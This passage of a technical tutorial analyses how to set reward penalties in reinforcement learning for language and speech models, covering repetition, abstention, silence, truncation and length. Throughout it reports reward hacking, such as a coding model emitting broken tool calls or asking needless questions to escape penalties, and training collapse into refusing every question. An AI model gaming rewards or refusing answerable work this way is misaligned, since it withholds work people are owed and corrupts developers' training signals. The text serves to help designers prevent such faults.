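The same calculation works less well on two other texts. Each number or symbol in the algebra example counts as a token, and commas don't count in either example.

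| Text | Trigrams | Distinct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| the cat sat on the cat sat on the cat sat | 9 | 4 | 0.56 |
| the cat sat there, a feline was seated there, the animal took its place | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| x + 2 = 5, x + 2 − 2 = 5 − 2, x = 3 | 15 | 13 | 0.13 |

The second text makes the same statement three times but receives no penalty because the wording changes. The third is a correct solution with no unnecessary steps, but it loses points because each line of algebra repeats parts of the one before. A policy trained with this penalty can therefore raise its reward by paraphrasing its padding or leaving out necessary steps.

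The trigram score also tends to rise with length. A long solution uses the same variable names and stock phrases many times, so the share of distinct trigrams falls even if no passage is redundant. This makes a trigram penalty partly a length penalty. An output with fewer than $n$ words contains no n-grams, so the program needs a special case to avoid dividing by zero. The usual choice is a penalty of zero, which gives very short outputs a further advantage.

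The penalty also depends on how the program splits the text. A rule that splits at spaces may treat a whole Chinese sentence as one word and find nothing to penalise. Splitting with the model's own tokenizer avoids this, but one word may then become several tokens, so a value of $n$ chosen for words will cover less text.

### Choosing n, a tolerance and a scope

When $n$ is small, the penalty catches short repeated phrases but also penalizes ordinary language. Increasing $n$ enough makes this rare, but the penalty then misses a sentence that keeps returning with different text in between. With $n = 40$, for example, a policy could write "wait, let me check that again" fifty times without penalty if it wrote something new after each one.

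A large $n$ can still catch a continuous loop of a short phrase. Suppose $n = 40$ and a five-token phrase keeps repeating. The 40 tokens that start at the second copy are identical to the 40 that start at the first, so the rule detects the loop after 45 tokens, or nine copies. In general, it detects a loop with a period of $k$ tokens after $k + n$ tokens. There is therefore little reason to use trigrams if the fault is an endless loop. Trigrams make more sense for stock phrases scattered through an answer, but then the rule needs to allow some repetition of ordinary phrases.

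The formula above has no threshold, so it penalizes even the first repeated trigram. To build in that allowance, a designer can subtract a tolerance from the score and penalize only the excess. With a tolerance of 0.2, the algebra receives no penalty and the cat sentence receives a penalty of 0.36. Applying the full score as the penalty once it passes 0.2 would create a jump like the one in the silence rule of ReaLchords.

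A reasonable way to choose the tolerance is to score correct outputs from the starting model and allow as much repetition as most of them contain. These outputs should be about as long as those expected in training, since the score depends on length. Code, tables and quotations from the question may need a separate allowance, or the program can skip them.

A repetition penalty can apply to the whole output or only to the repeated tokens. A whole-output penalty is a single number that can be added to any reward, including one used with GRPO. But GRPO in its usual form gives every token in an output the same advantage, so a sound first page of working is penalised as much as the loop that follows it.

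A score based on the share of n-grams that are repeated can also hide a loop in a long output. If a loop adds 400 repeated n-grams and nothing else repeats, the score is about 0.2 in an output of 2,000 tokens and 0.04 in one of 10,000. A policy can therefore reduce the penalty by adding padding that doesn't repeat instead of removing the loop.

### Penalising only the repeated tokens

Yeo and colleagues avoided both problems by attaching the penalty to individual tokens. Their program reads the output from left to right and records every run of 40 tokens. When a run occurs again, each token in the new copy receives a reward of −0.05. Penalties from overlapping repeats do not add up, so no token is penalized by more than 0.05.

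With $n = 3$, the rule doesn't penalise the first four words of the cat sentence but penalises the other seven by 0.05 each, for a total of 0.35. At the actual setting of 40 tokens, it subtracts 40 × 0.05 = 2 points for the shortest repeat it detects, which is as much as the best possible correct answer earns.

To make the location count, the researchers also changed the advantage in PPO. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ reduces the influence of a later reward on an earlier token by multiplying it by $\gamma$ for every token in between. PPO normally uses one discount factor for all rewards. Yeo and colleagues gave each kind its own:

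$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \left(\gamma_c^{\,l}\, c_{t+l} + \gamma_p^{\,l}\, q_{t+l}\right) - V(s_t)$$

Here $c$ is the length-dependent reward for the answer, which arrives only at the last token, and $q$ is the repetition penalty at each token. With $\gamma_c = 1$, the answer's reward counts in full even for the first line of working. With $\gamma_p = 0.99$, a penalty 100 tokens ahead counts for 37 per cent of its value and one 500 tokens ahead for less than 1 per cent, so the penalty mainly affects tokens close to the repetition.

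The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B once with the penalty and once without it. The run with the penalty produced better results on the test benchmarks and shorter working. They then varied the discount factors while keeping the penalty's size fixed. The table gives percentage accuracy on four benchmarks.

| Discount for the answer, $\gamma_c$ | Discount for repetition, $\gamma_p$ | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro-1k |
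|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 2.1 | 19.5 | 30.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

Discounting the answer's reward clearly does harm. With a discount factor of 0.99, all four scores were lower than before reinforcement learning. The model also switched between approaches more often, perhaps because early steps towards a correct answer no longer received enough credit.

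The case for discounting the penalty is weaker. A factor of 0.999 gave the best score on three of the four benchmarks, but on TheoremQA it beat no discount by only 0.3 points. A factor of 0.99, which the researchers used in most of their other experiments, did better than no discount only on MATH-500. These accuracy scores support at most a mild discount, though the researchers may be right to conclude that a lower factor enforces the repetition penalty more effectively.

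### Why low accuracy needs a stronger penalty

Yeo and colleagues noticed that they needed a stronger penalty when the policy was getting few training questions right. This is because their reward rises with length for wrong answers and falls slightly with length for correct ones, so the average pressure to write more is greatest when most answers are wrong.

Measured from the start of a loop, the discounted penalty can never exceed $0.05/(1 - 0.99)$, or 5 points, however long the loop continues. Stretching a wrong answer from a quarter to three quarters of the limit gains 7.1 points, so a long enough loop still increases the total reward on a question the model always fails. If the model succeeds half the time, with or without the loop, the expected gain is only 3.2 points, and the penalty outweighs it. By this rough calculation, the penalty makes such a loop unprofitable once accuracy exceeds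 about 27 per cent.

So a fixed penalty can work on easy questions and fail on hard ones in the same training run. It can also become stronger than necessary as the policy improves. The researchers suggest adjusting the penalty during training but did not try this. Lowering the length reward for wrong answers would reduce the problem by addressing its cause.

### A trigram penalty that lowered accuracy

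Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025) tested a different version of the penalty in *HAPO*, a method for shortening a model's reasoning. For each training question, HAPO records the length of the shortest correct answer so far and rewards correct answers that are shorter still. They cited Yeo and colleagues for the repetition penalty but changed it substantially, using trigrams instead of runs of 40 tokens, penalising the whole output and training with GRPO. The penalty's weight was 1.0, the same as the reward for a correct answer.

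The table compares HAPO with and without the penalty on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The benchmarks range from school arithmetic in GSM8K to competition problems in AIME 2024.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without penalty (%) | Accuracy with penalty (%) | Tokens without penalty | Tokens with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.08 | 73.57 | 661 | 404 |
| MATH500 | 81.05 | 73.05 | 2,978 | 2,782 |
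| AIME 2024 | 26.56 | 17.71 | 8,171 | 6,996 |

Answers became shorter on all three benchmarks, but accuracy fell by about 5, 8 and 9 points. The shorter length alone is unlikely to explain the loss, because accuracy fell more on MATH500, where answers were only 7 per cent shorter, than on GSM8K, where they were 39 per cent shorter. The policy may have dropped steps that restate or check an earlier result, since these repeat trigrams.

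Huang and colleagues suspect that the penalty was too strong, and their formula supports this. It divides the number of tokens that belong to any repeated trigram by the length of the output. If the first copy of a trigram counts too, every word of the cat sentence belongs to a repeated trigram, so the sentence scores 1.0 instead of 0.56. The short algebra solution goes from 0.13 to 0.65, because its two repeated trigrams cover 11 of its 17 tokens. Even if only the later copies count, the algebra solution scores 0.35.

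A penalty of this size also breaks a safeguard in HAPO. Without the penalty, a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one, because correct answers total at least 0.3 and wrong ones at most 0. A correct answer gets only the minimum of 0.3 once it is about one and a half times as long as the shortest on record. If its repetition score is 0.65, the penalty lowers its total to −0.35, and a short wrong answer without repetition scores higher. This could happen often, since the researchers expect most new answers to be longer than the shortest on record.

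Huang and colleagues sampled only two answers per question, which may have made matters worse. With two answers, group normalisation gives the better one the same positive advantage whether its reward is higher by 0.01 or by 1. Two correct answers of equal length that differ by a few repeated symbols can therefore produce a full-sized update in favour of the one with fewer.

It is also unclear what the penalty was supposed to fix. HAPO already favours short correct answers and never rewards a wrong answer for being longer, so it lacks the incentive that led to padding in Yeo and colleagues' experiments. The comparison covers accuracy and length but not repetition, so there is no evidence that the model had been repeating itself too much. Huang and colleagues suggest longer n-grams and a smaller weight but tested neither, so their result can't separate the effect of the trigrams from that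 of the weight.

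## Writing penalties against silence, early endings and outputs that never end

A policy can reduce a repetition penalty by writing less, and an empty output avoids it completely. A designer therefore has to consider silence, early endings and missing endings together. At each point the policy can continue, stop or output nothing, and training favours the option with the highest expected reward. Penalising one option therefore pushes the policy towards the others.

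### When answering is worth the risk

The simplest case is a choice between answering a question and abstaining, which means leaving it blank or writing something like "I don't know". Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ and abstaining earns 0. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward for answering is

$$p - \lambda(1-p) = (1+\lambda)p - \lambda$$

Answering pays when this is above zero, so when

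$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the policy should answer if it has more than a 50 per cent chance of being right. With $\lambda = 4.5$, the threshold is 4.5/5.5, or about 82 per cent. A designer who wants a threshold $t$ can set $\lambda = t/(1-t)$, which is 9 for a threshold of 90 per cent.

A penalty for silence lowers the confidence a model needs before answering scores better than abstaining. If a correct answer scores $1$, a wrong one $-\lambda$ and silence $-c$, answering has the higher expected score when the probability of being correct, $p$, is above $(\lambda - c)/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, raising $c$ from 0 to 0.5 lowers this threshold from 50 to 25 per cent. Once $c$ is larger than $\lambda$, even a guess with no chance of being correct scores better than silence.

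Cursor has described this calculation for Tab, a model in its code editor that suggests the programmer's next edit. The post *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) gives an example in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is $0.75p - 0.25(1-p)$, or $p - 0.25$, so the model should make a suggestion when $p$ is above 0.25. This is the same as $\lambda = 1/3$.

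These numbers are only an illustration. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code. After training, Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous model, and its accept rate was 28 per cent higher. If both are relative changes over the same amount of use, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all the suggestions that disappeared were ones they would have rejected. Jain does not give the accept rates themselves, so readers can't compare them with the intended threshold.

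Cursor had more trouble with Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer had learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell until the researchers noticed and changed the reward.

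They found a similar loophole in how they handled tool calls, the commands a model issues to read a file or run a program. At first they discarded every example with an invalid call. Composer then learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, since these examples never received a negative reward. The researchers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Dropping faulty outputs from training gives the policy another way to avoid a penalty.

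### How training can lead to constant refusal

The threshold describes the best policy under the rule, but training may not find that policy. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that the same rule can teach a model to refuse every question, including those it would almost always get right. This is a single preprint from August 2026, and its claims still need independent confirmation.

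In one of the simulated cases, half the questions are easy, with a 90 per cent chance that the model answers correctly, and half are hard, with a 20 per cent chance. With $\lambda = 4.5$, answering an easy question earns 0.45 points on average and answering a hard one loses 3.4. The best policy answers only the easy half, but answering everything loses about 1.5 points per question, while refusing everything loses nothing. If the policy can't yet tell the two kinds apart well, the large losses on hard questions make it less likely to answer questions of either kind.

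Once the policy has almost stopped answering, it has little chance of recovering. Let $P$ be its probability of answering and $v = \log(P/(1-P))$ the corresponding quantity inside the network. The reward and the KL penalty together push $v$ by an amount proportional to

$$P(1-P)\left[(1+\lambda)p - \lambda - \beta(v - v_0)\right]$$

where $v_0$ is the value of $v$ in the reference model and $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. The factor $P(1-P)$ is 0.25 when the policy answers half the time and only about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 attempts. It shrinks both the reward for answering easy questions and the pull of the KL penalty. In practice the policy hardly ever samples an answer, so training has almost no successes to reinforce.

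The KL penalty also does little to discourage total refusal. If the reference model answers 88 per cent of questions, refusing everything gives a divergence of log(1/0.12), or about 2.1. Even with $\beta = 0.05$, the top of the range that Che and colleagues consider typical, this subtracts only 0.11 points. In the simulated case, refusal saves about 1.3 points if the reference model answers easy and hard questions equally often. Measuring the divergence over the reference model's outputs instead of the policy's would prevent total refusal, because that divergence grows without limit as $P$ approaches zero, but the penalty does not usually take this form.

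According to Che and colleagues, the collapse needs three conditions:

- Answering every training question has to lose points on average.
- The questions have to share a limited internal signal, so that learning to refuse hard questions also lowers the probability of answering easy ones. If each question had its own independent setting, training would reach approximately the right threshold.
- The policy has to be able to abstain during training.

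In their analysis, removing any one of these prevents the collapse. The average loss is the easiest to check in advance. If the starting model would answer a share $q$ of the training questions correctly, answering all of them loses points when $\lambda$ is above $q/(1-q)$. For a model that gets 40 per cent right, the limit is about 0.67. The designer can lower $\lambda$ or remove some of the hardest questions until answering everything at least breaks even.

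A developer who watches only the average reward can mistake the collapse for steady improvement. The reward starts below zero because the model is answering too many hard questions, and it rises towards zero as the model stops answering. The training log should therefore also include the share of questions answered.

### Experiments with two language models

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 models with short factual questions and $\lambda = 4.5$. The model usually failed on 80 per cent of the training questions and answered the other 20 per cent correctly at least nine times out of ten. The first token had to mark either an answer or a refusal, and a refusal ended the output immediately. This let the researchers directly read the probability of answering instead of estimating it from samples.

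The researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model three times and tracked how likely it was to answer 500 easy questions that were not in the training set. The median probability fell from 1.000 to below 0.008 within ten updates, and to 0.00002 or less by update 8,000. When they forced the model to answer, it still got 94 to 97 per cent right, so it had not lost the ability to answer correctly.

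A control experiment removed the reward's influence on the hard training questions but kept the KL penalty. The median probability on the easy questions stayed at 1.000 in all three runs. This is strong evidence that losses on the hard questions caused the refusals on the easy ones. By the end of the main runs, both the reward and the KL penalty had practically stopped changing the model on a fixed test batch.

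The 7-billion-parameter experiment had only one run. Given the option to refuse, the model already answered only 51 per cent of the questions it could answer. Its median probability of answering also collapsed within ten updates and stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 updates, before recovering between updates 6,310 and 7,943. The final median was 1.0 but the mean was only 0.65, so the model still refused many easy questions. A collapse may therefore be temporary, but few developers would continue training for thousands of updates in the hope of a recovery.

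The researchers built the training mixture to meet their conditions and tested only one model family. They did not test refusals in the model's own words, without a special first token. The full-model runs did not use group normalisation, which can change the effective $\lambda$. The researchers note that two earlier projects, TruthRL and TIAR, reduced false answers with $\lambda = 1$ without runaway refusal. This doesn't contradict the theory, because at $\lambda = 1$ the model only has to get more than half the questions right to avoid an average loss.

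### Training a confidence report instead

Che and colleagues propose removing the option to abstain during training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. With $Y = 1$ for a right answer and $Y = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2$$

The squared term is the *Brier score*, which is best on average when the reported confidence equals the true chance of being right. After training, the developer shows an answer only if its confidence exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The training signal doesn't disappear when confidence is low, because every question still produces an answer to score.

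The weight $\alpha$ on correctness has to be greater than 1. Without a reward for correctness, a model with a 30 per cent chance of success would score 0.79 on average if it tried to answer correctly and reported a confidence of 0.3, but 1 if it answered wrongly on purpose and reported 0. With $\alpha = 2$, the honest attempt scores 1.39 on average, while deliberate failure still scores 1.

The experiments used $\alpha = 2$. Of the questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model could answer reliably, only 47 per cent passed the 82 per cent threshold before training, and 78 to 81 per cent did afterwards. Its accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent. The single run of the larger model ended with 98 per cent passing and an accuracy of 94 per cent. Both models' confidence came from a small added component that read the model's internal state. It is unclear whether confidence stated in words would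 work as well.

Jain describes a similar arrangement in an earlier product, a filter that Parth Thakkar found in GitHub Copilot in 2022. A small separate model scored each code suggestion, and Copilot hid suggestions that scored below 15 per cent. Jain and his colleagues trained Tab itself to abstain because they wanted to use what the larger model had already learned about code.

### Silence in speech models

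Full-duplex speech models listen and speak at the same time, so they have to keep deciding whether to talk, and they should stop when the user interrupts. In *SteerDuplex*, Tyagi, Selvakumar and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that never speaks can earn a reward for stopping. They prevented this by giving the reward only if the model had been speaking before the interruption. A separate check rejected silent audio.

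They studied the problem further by training with different rewards and counting empty outputs among 96 samples for each.

| Reward used in training | Empty outputs out of 96 |
|---|---|
| Responding promptly | 25 |
| Quality of the text | 47 |
| Match to requested delivery | 41 |
| Audio quality | 41 |
| Combination of rewards | 4 |

The model trained only on promptness scored 0.670 on its own reward but zero on a shared test of conversational behaviour. The model trained on the combined reward did far better but still produced some empty outputs.

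In the main training run, the model could also stop talking too easily, for example when a listener said "mm-hm" without wanting to interrupt. Tyagi and colleagues therefore rewarded it for sustaining an answer, with a target of four seconds, and later added a bonus for continuing through noise and short listener feedback. The version they selected spoke for 3.20 seconds after such feedback, compared with 2.60 before reinforcement learning.

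When they trained it for longer, the reward for handling interruptions rose from 0.450 to 0.793, but the continuation fell to 2.00 seconds. Even the selected version stopped while the other person was talking in 32.3 per cent of utterances, compared with 23.6 per cent for the starting model. A penalty for talking over people and a penalty for stopping too soon have opposite effects, so a developer has to measure both faults.

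The definition of silence matters too. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) divides each conversation into one-minute blocks and counts a block as silent if it contains fewer than three words. Prolonged silence begins with the first of two consecutive silent blocks. Like the 4 per cent tolerance in ReaLchords, this definition ignores ordinary pauses, but it can also miss a silence of more than two minutes if only one block counts as silent and the blocks on either side contain enough speech. It is better suited to detecting a model that has gone quiet for good than to penalising short outputs.

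### Pauses and cut-off speech

Text-to-speech models need rules for much shorter silences. *M5-TTS* (2026) sets one limit for gaps between characters inside a sentence and an allowed range for pauses at punctuation. Each gap scores 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it isn't, and the pause score is the average. In a passage with 50 gaps, a single ten-second silence lowers the score only from 1 to 0.98, the same as a pause slightly too long.

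*SCIC* (2026) takes the length of the error into account. A pause inside the target range earns 1, and outside it the reward is

$$\max\left(-1,\; 1 - \frac{2 \times \text{distance from the range}}{\text{width of the range}}\right)$$

If the target is 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, a pause of 0.7 seconds earns 0 and one of 0.8 seconds or more earns −1. Of two pauses outside the target range, the closer one earns more, unless both earn the minimum. A wider target range also makes the penalty rise more slowly, so changing the range changes the strength of the rule.

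Speech can also end too soon. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets*, trained a speech model to favour token sequences that the original model considered probable. Some outputs abruptly became shorter, cutting off the speech, probably because the reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, so each extra token lowers it. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a sequence of 10 tokens gets about 9 times the reward of one with 20. The researchers also sharpened the reward by raising it to a power. Squaring it would increase that ratio to about 87.

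They responded by sharpening the reward gradually and by raising the learning rate at first, then lowering it. Cut-off outputs became much less common. When they went back to a fixed learning rate, outputs again tended to shorten suddenly. These measures make the loophole harder to exploit, but the reward still favours short sequences. Scoring the average log-probability per token would address the cause more directly, though it could favour long, predictable outputs.

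Some speech models have the opposite fault and talk more slowly, which raises their score because speech-recognition software then makes fewer mistakes. *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (2025) counters this by deducting 0.2 points from a rollout that is 20 per cent longer or shorter than the median for its group. This discourages unusually slow outputs, but if all the rollouts slow down together, the median rises with them and the penalty stays the same. A target based on the length of the text would avoid this. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) penalises outlying durations and rewards plausible pause timing.

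Another way to prevent outputs that are too short or too long is to penalise deviation from a known target length. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) describes a model that imitates users in conversation. The model receives no penalty if its reply length is within an allowed range around that of the real user's reply. Beyond that range, the penalty grows in proportion to the error, with a larger weight for replies that are too short. The penalty is capped at 0.25 in one of the two domains and 0.40 in the other, even for an empty reply. Whether this is enough to deter empty replies depends on how much reward they would otherwise earn or avoid losing.

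### The cost of one more token

Small rewards or penalties for each token can strongly affect when an output ends. In an early version of *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025), almost every token earned a non-negative reward, while the end-of-sequence token received no distinct signal. The model learned to keep writing because each additional token could add to its total reward. The researchers fixed this by giving one score for the whole output, only at the end-of-sequence token.

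The KL penalty can have the opposite effect and shorten outputs, because it usually subtracts from the reward at each token. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) warns that this lowers the reward for longer responses and could prevent a model from learning to reason at length. If $\beta$ is 0.05 and the average log-ratio to the reference model is 0.02, each token loses 0.001 points. A thousand-token response then loses a full point, as much as many tasks award for a correct answer. A developer whose outputs are becoming too short should check the KL penalty as well as the length rules.

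### Outputs without an ending

An output can reach the length limit before the policy produces an end-of-sequence token. When training uses a learned reward model, such an output has no valid score. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes a common solution, the EOS trick, which gives every such output a reward of −1. This penalty supplies the missing score and trains the policy to finish within the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also recommends using the reward model only on finished outputs and penalising the rest.

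*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) gives −10 as an example of the penalty for an unfinished output, but the right value depends on the reward model, whose scores have no natural zero. If a poor but finished output scores −3 and an unfinished one gets −1, the model earns a higher reward by running into the length limit. A designer can avoid this by setting the penalty below the scores of nearly all finished outputs from the starting model.

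The scoring program also has to detect that the ending is missing. *CoRe* (2026) describes a model that rewrites search queries for a video service. The service cut off each rewritten query at a maximum length, and the reward was based on the shortened version, so a query was not penalised for exceeding the limit. Within the limit, the policy also learned to mention several possible meanings, which raised its score by matching more keywords. The researchers multiplied the reward by one factor that fell as the query grew beyond a target length and another that penalised any query that was cut off.

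### A graded penalty for overlong outputs

A fixed penalty at the limit treats a nearly finished solution like an endless loop. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system for reasoning models from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses a penalty that starts before the limit. For an output of length $|y|$, it adds

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0, & |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\ \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}}, & L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\ -1, & |y| > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

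$L_{\max}$ is 20,480 tokens and $L_{\text{cache}}$, the length of the penalty zone, is 4,096, so the penalty starts after 16,384 tokens. The reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

| Output | Answer reward | Length term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 16,000 tokens | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, 18,432 tokens | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right, 20,000 tokens | 1 | −0.88 | 0.12 |
| Wrong, 5,000 tokens | −1 | 0 | −1 |
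| Cut off at 20,480 tokens, no answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |

A right answer always scores higher than a wrong one, however long it is, but the penalty still encourages the policy to stop early on some hard problems. Suppose it has reached 16,384 tokens and could either guess now or use the whole penalty zone. Using the whole zone loses 1 point, and a right answer is worth 2 points more than a wrong one. Continuing therefore raises the expected score only if it increases the chance of being right by more than 50 percentage points. Stopping halfway through the zone loses 0.5 points, so the chance needs to increase by more than 25 percentage points.

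The researchers added their changes one at a time and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, averaging 32 attempts per problem.

| Training method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| With cut-off outputs left out of the update | 36 |
| With more room to raise the probability of rare tokens | 38 |
| With the graded length penalty | 41 |
| With equal weight for every token | 42 |
| With questions removed if all answers were right or all wrong | 50 |

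By default, the system had penalised every cut-off output, including those with sound reasoning. Leaving these outputs out of the update raised accuracy by 6 points, and adding the graded penalty later raised it by 3. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 3 points is about one problem. The researchers tested the changes in only one order, and the table has no measure of variation between training runs. These results are moderate evidence that fixed penalties for cut-off outputs can do harm, and weaker evidence that the graded penalty helps.

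Excluding cut-off outputs from training could also create the same kind of loophole as Composer's broken tool calls. A finished wrong answer loses a point, but one that runs into the limit has no effect on training. The results don't show whether *DAPO* kept excluding these outputs after adding the graded penalty. If it did, a wrong answer that ended just before the limit would score nearly −2, while one that ran past it would go unpenalised. A developer who uses both measures should watch whether the share of cut-off outputs grows.

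*ReToolSQL* (2026) reuses the graded penalty to train a model that writes database queries. The penalty starts at 6,000 tokens and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at 8,000. The researchers say that performance is not sensitive to the exact weights as long as the reward for a correct query result dominates, but they also say that they did not search for the best weights. The 0.5 maximum is therefore a workable example rather than a tested recommendation.

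## Calculating a first weight before training

A designer who can't test many weights can still rule out bad ones by arithmetic. The designer writes down outputs the policy could produce, scores them, and finds the weights at which the wanted output scores highest. This requires the scoring program and a few sample outputs, but no training run.

### Scoring the alternatives by hand

1. Collect a good output, one with the fault, and an empty one or a refusal. If the starting model never shows the fault, write an example by hand.
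2. Run the scoring program on each and record the task reward and the penalty term separately.
3. Write each total with the weight as an unknown, $w$, and solve for the values at which the good output scores highest.

Suppose the penalty term is a repetition score and the task reward favours long answers, so padding pays.

| Output | Task reward | Repetition score | Total at $w = 0.25$ | Total at $w = 1$ | Total at $w = 8$ |
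|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.675 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Padded answer | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.775 | 0.4 | −3.1 |
| Empty output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.25 the padded answer wins, and at 8 the empty output wins. The lower bound comes from comparing the good answer with the faulty one, since the penalty has to cost more than the fault earns:

$$w > \frac{T_{\text{fault}} - T_{\text{good}}}{P_{\text{fault}} - P_{\text{good}}} = \frac{0.2}{0.4} = 0.5$$

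The upper bound comes from comparing the good answer with giving up:

$$w < \frac{T_{\text{good}} - T_{\text{empty}}}{P_{\text{good}} - P_{\text{empty}}} = \frac{0.7}{0.1} = 7$$

The range for the weight runs from the highest lower bound among the faults to the lowest upper bound among the prompts. Starting near the lower end is usually safer, because the designer can raise a weight that is too low, but a policy that has stopped attempting the task because the weight was too high may not recover.

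Sometimes no weight works because the lower bound is above the upper bound, and the designer has to change the rule. For example, if the good answer had a repetition score of 0.4, the lower bound would be 2 and the upper bound 1.75. Subtracting a tolerance of 0.3 from both scores leaves 0.1 and 0.2, which raises the upper bound back to 7.

### Length penalties and the shortest solution

Feng, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, a method for shortening a model's reasoning, derive the upper bound for a penalty on every token. A right answer earns 1, and an immediate wrong answer has almost no length and earns about 0. If $L^*$ is the shortest length that solves the problem and $\alpha$ is the weight per token, solving it beats giving up only if

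$$1 - \alpha L^* > 0, \quad\text{so}\quad \alpha < \frac{1}{L^*}$$

The limit is 0.002 for a problem that needs 500 tokens and 0.000125 for one that needs 8,000.

| Weight per token | Total for a 500-token solution | Cost of 500 tokens of padding | Total for an 8,000-token solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0 | 1 | −15 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −7 |
| 0.000125 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

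A weight low enough to leave the long problem worth solving penalizes padding on the short one only slightly. If the padding earns nothing, even a small penalty ranks the shorter answer higher. But if 500 tokens of padding earn 0.1 points, the weight has to be above 0.0002 to deter it, and 0.0002 is already too high for the 8,000-token problem, so no single weight works for both.

Feng and colleagues assume that the attempt succeeds. The bound extends to uncertain attempts by simple arithmetic, which does not come from *PACE*. If an attempt of length $L$ succeeds with probability $p$, its expected total is $p - \alpha L$, so it beats giving up when

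$$\alpha < \frac{p}{L}$$

For an 8,000-token attempt that succeeds a quarter of the time, the limit falls from 0.000125 to about 0.00003. If a quick guess succeeds with probability $g$, the limit is $(p-g)/L$. On a question with four options, $g = 0.25$ for a random guess, so a 2,000-token attempt that is right half the time has a limit of 0.000125 instead of 0.00025.

Feng and colleagues adjust the penalty for difficulty by multiplying it by $1 - \cos(\pi\rho/2)$, where $\rho$ is the share of attempts at the problem that succeed. The factor is 0.08 when a quarter succeed, 0.29 when half do and 1 when all do. They argue that this keeps the weight below the bound because easy problems usually take fewer tokens to solve. But a model can reliably solve some problems that take many tokens, and those would get the full weight.

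The penalty used in training runs from 0 for the shortest rollout in the group to 1 for the longest, rather than adding a fixed amount per token. A right answer therefore can't score below zero unless the weight exceeds 1. Training without the difficulty factor still lowered accuracy from 52.7 to 42.5 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 93.1 to 80.2 per cent on MATH500. Keeping right answers above zero is therefore probably not enough to protect accuracy, although these results don't test the per-token bound.

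### How the form of the penalty changes the bounds

A penalty based on a count grows with the output, so its upper bound depends on the task. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a model to write a requested number of tokens, between 100 and 4,000. A right answer scores 1, and each token above or below the target subtracts 0.0003. An empty output therefore loses 1.2 points when the target is 4,000. A model that gives up does best by writing a wrong answer of the requested length, which scores 0. A right answer scores higher than that unless it misses the target by more than 3,333 tokens.

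*HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) reuses the *L1* penalties with targets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. At a weight of 0.0003, the penalty for missing the target by 10 per cent would be 0.03 points at the shortest target and 0.49 at the longest. A per-token weight therefore needs to be recalculated before it is reused for longer outputs.

Measuring excess length as a fraction of a reference length avoids this problem. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) compares each successful rollout with a chosen percentile of the successful lengths for the same prompt. The penalty starts after a tolerated excess and rises to a cap. If the tolerance is 20 per cent and the penalty rises linearly to a cap of 0.3 at 100 per cent, an answer 60 per cent longer than the reference loses 0.15, whether it has 800 tokens against a reference of 500 or 12,800 against 8,000. If success earns 1 and failure 0, any cap below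 1 satisfies the upper bound at every length.

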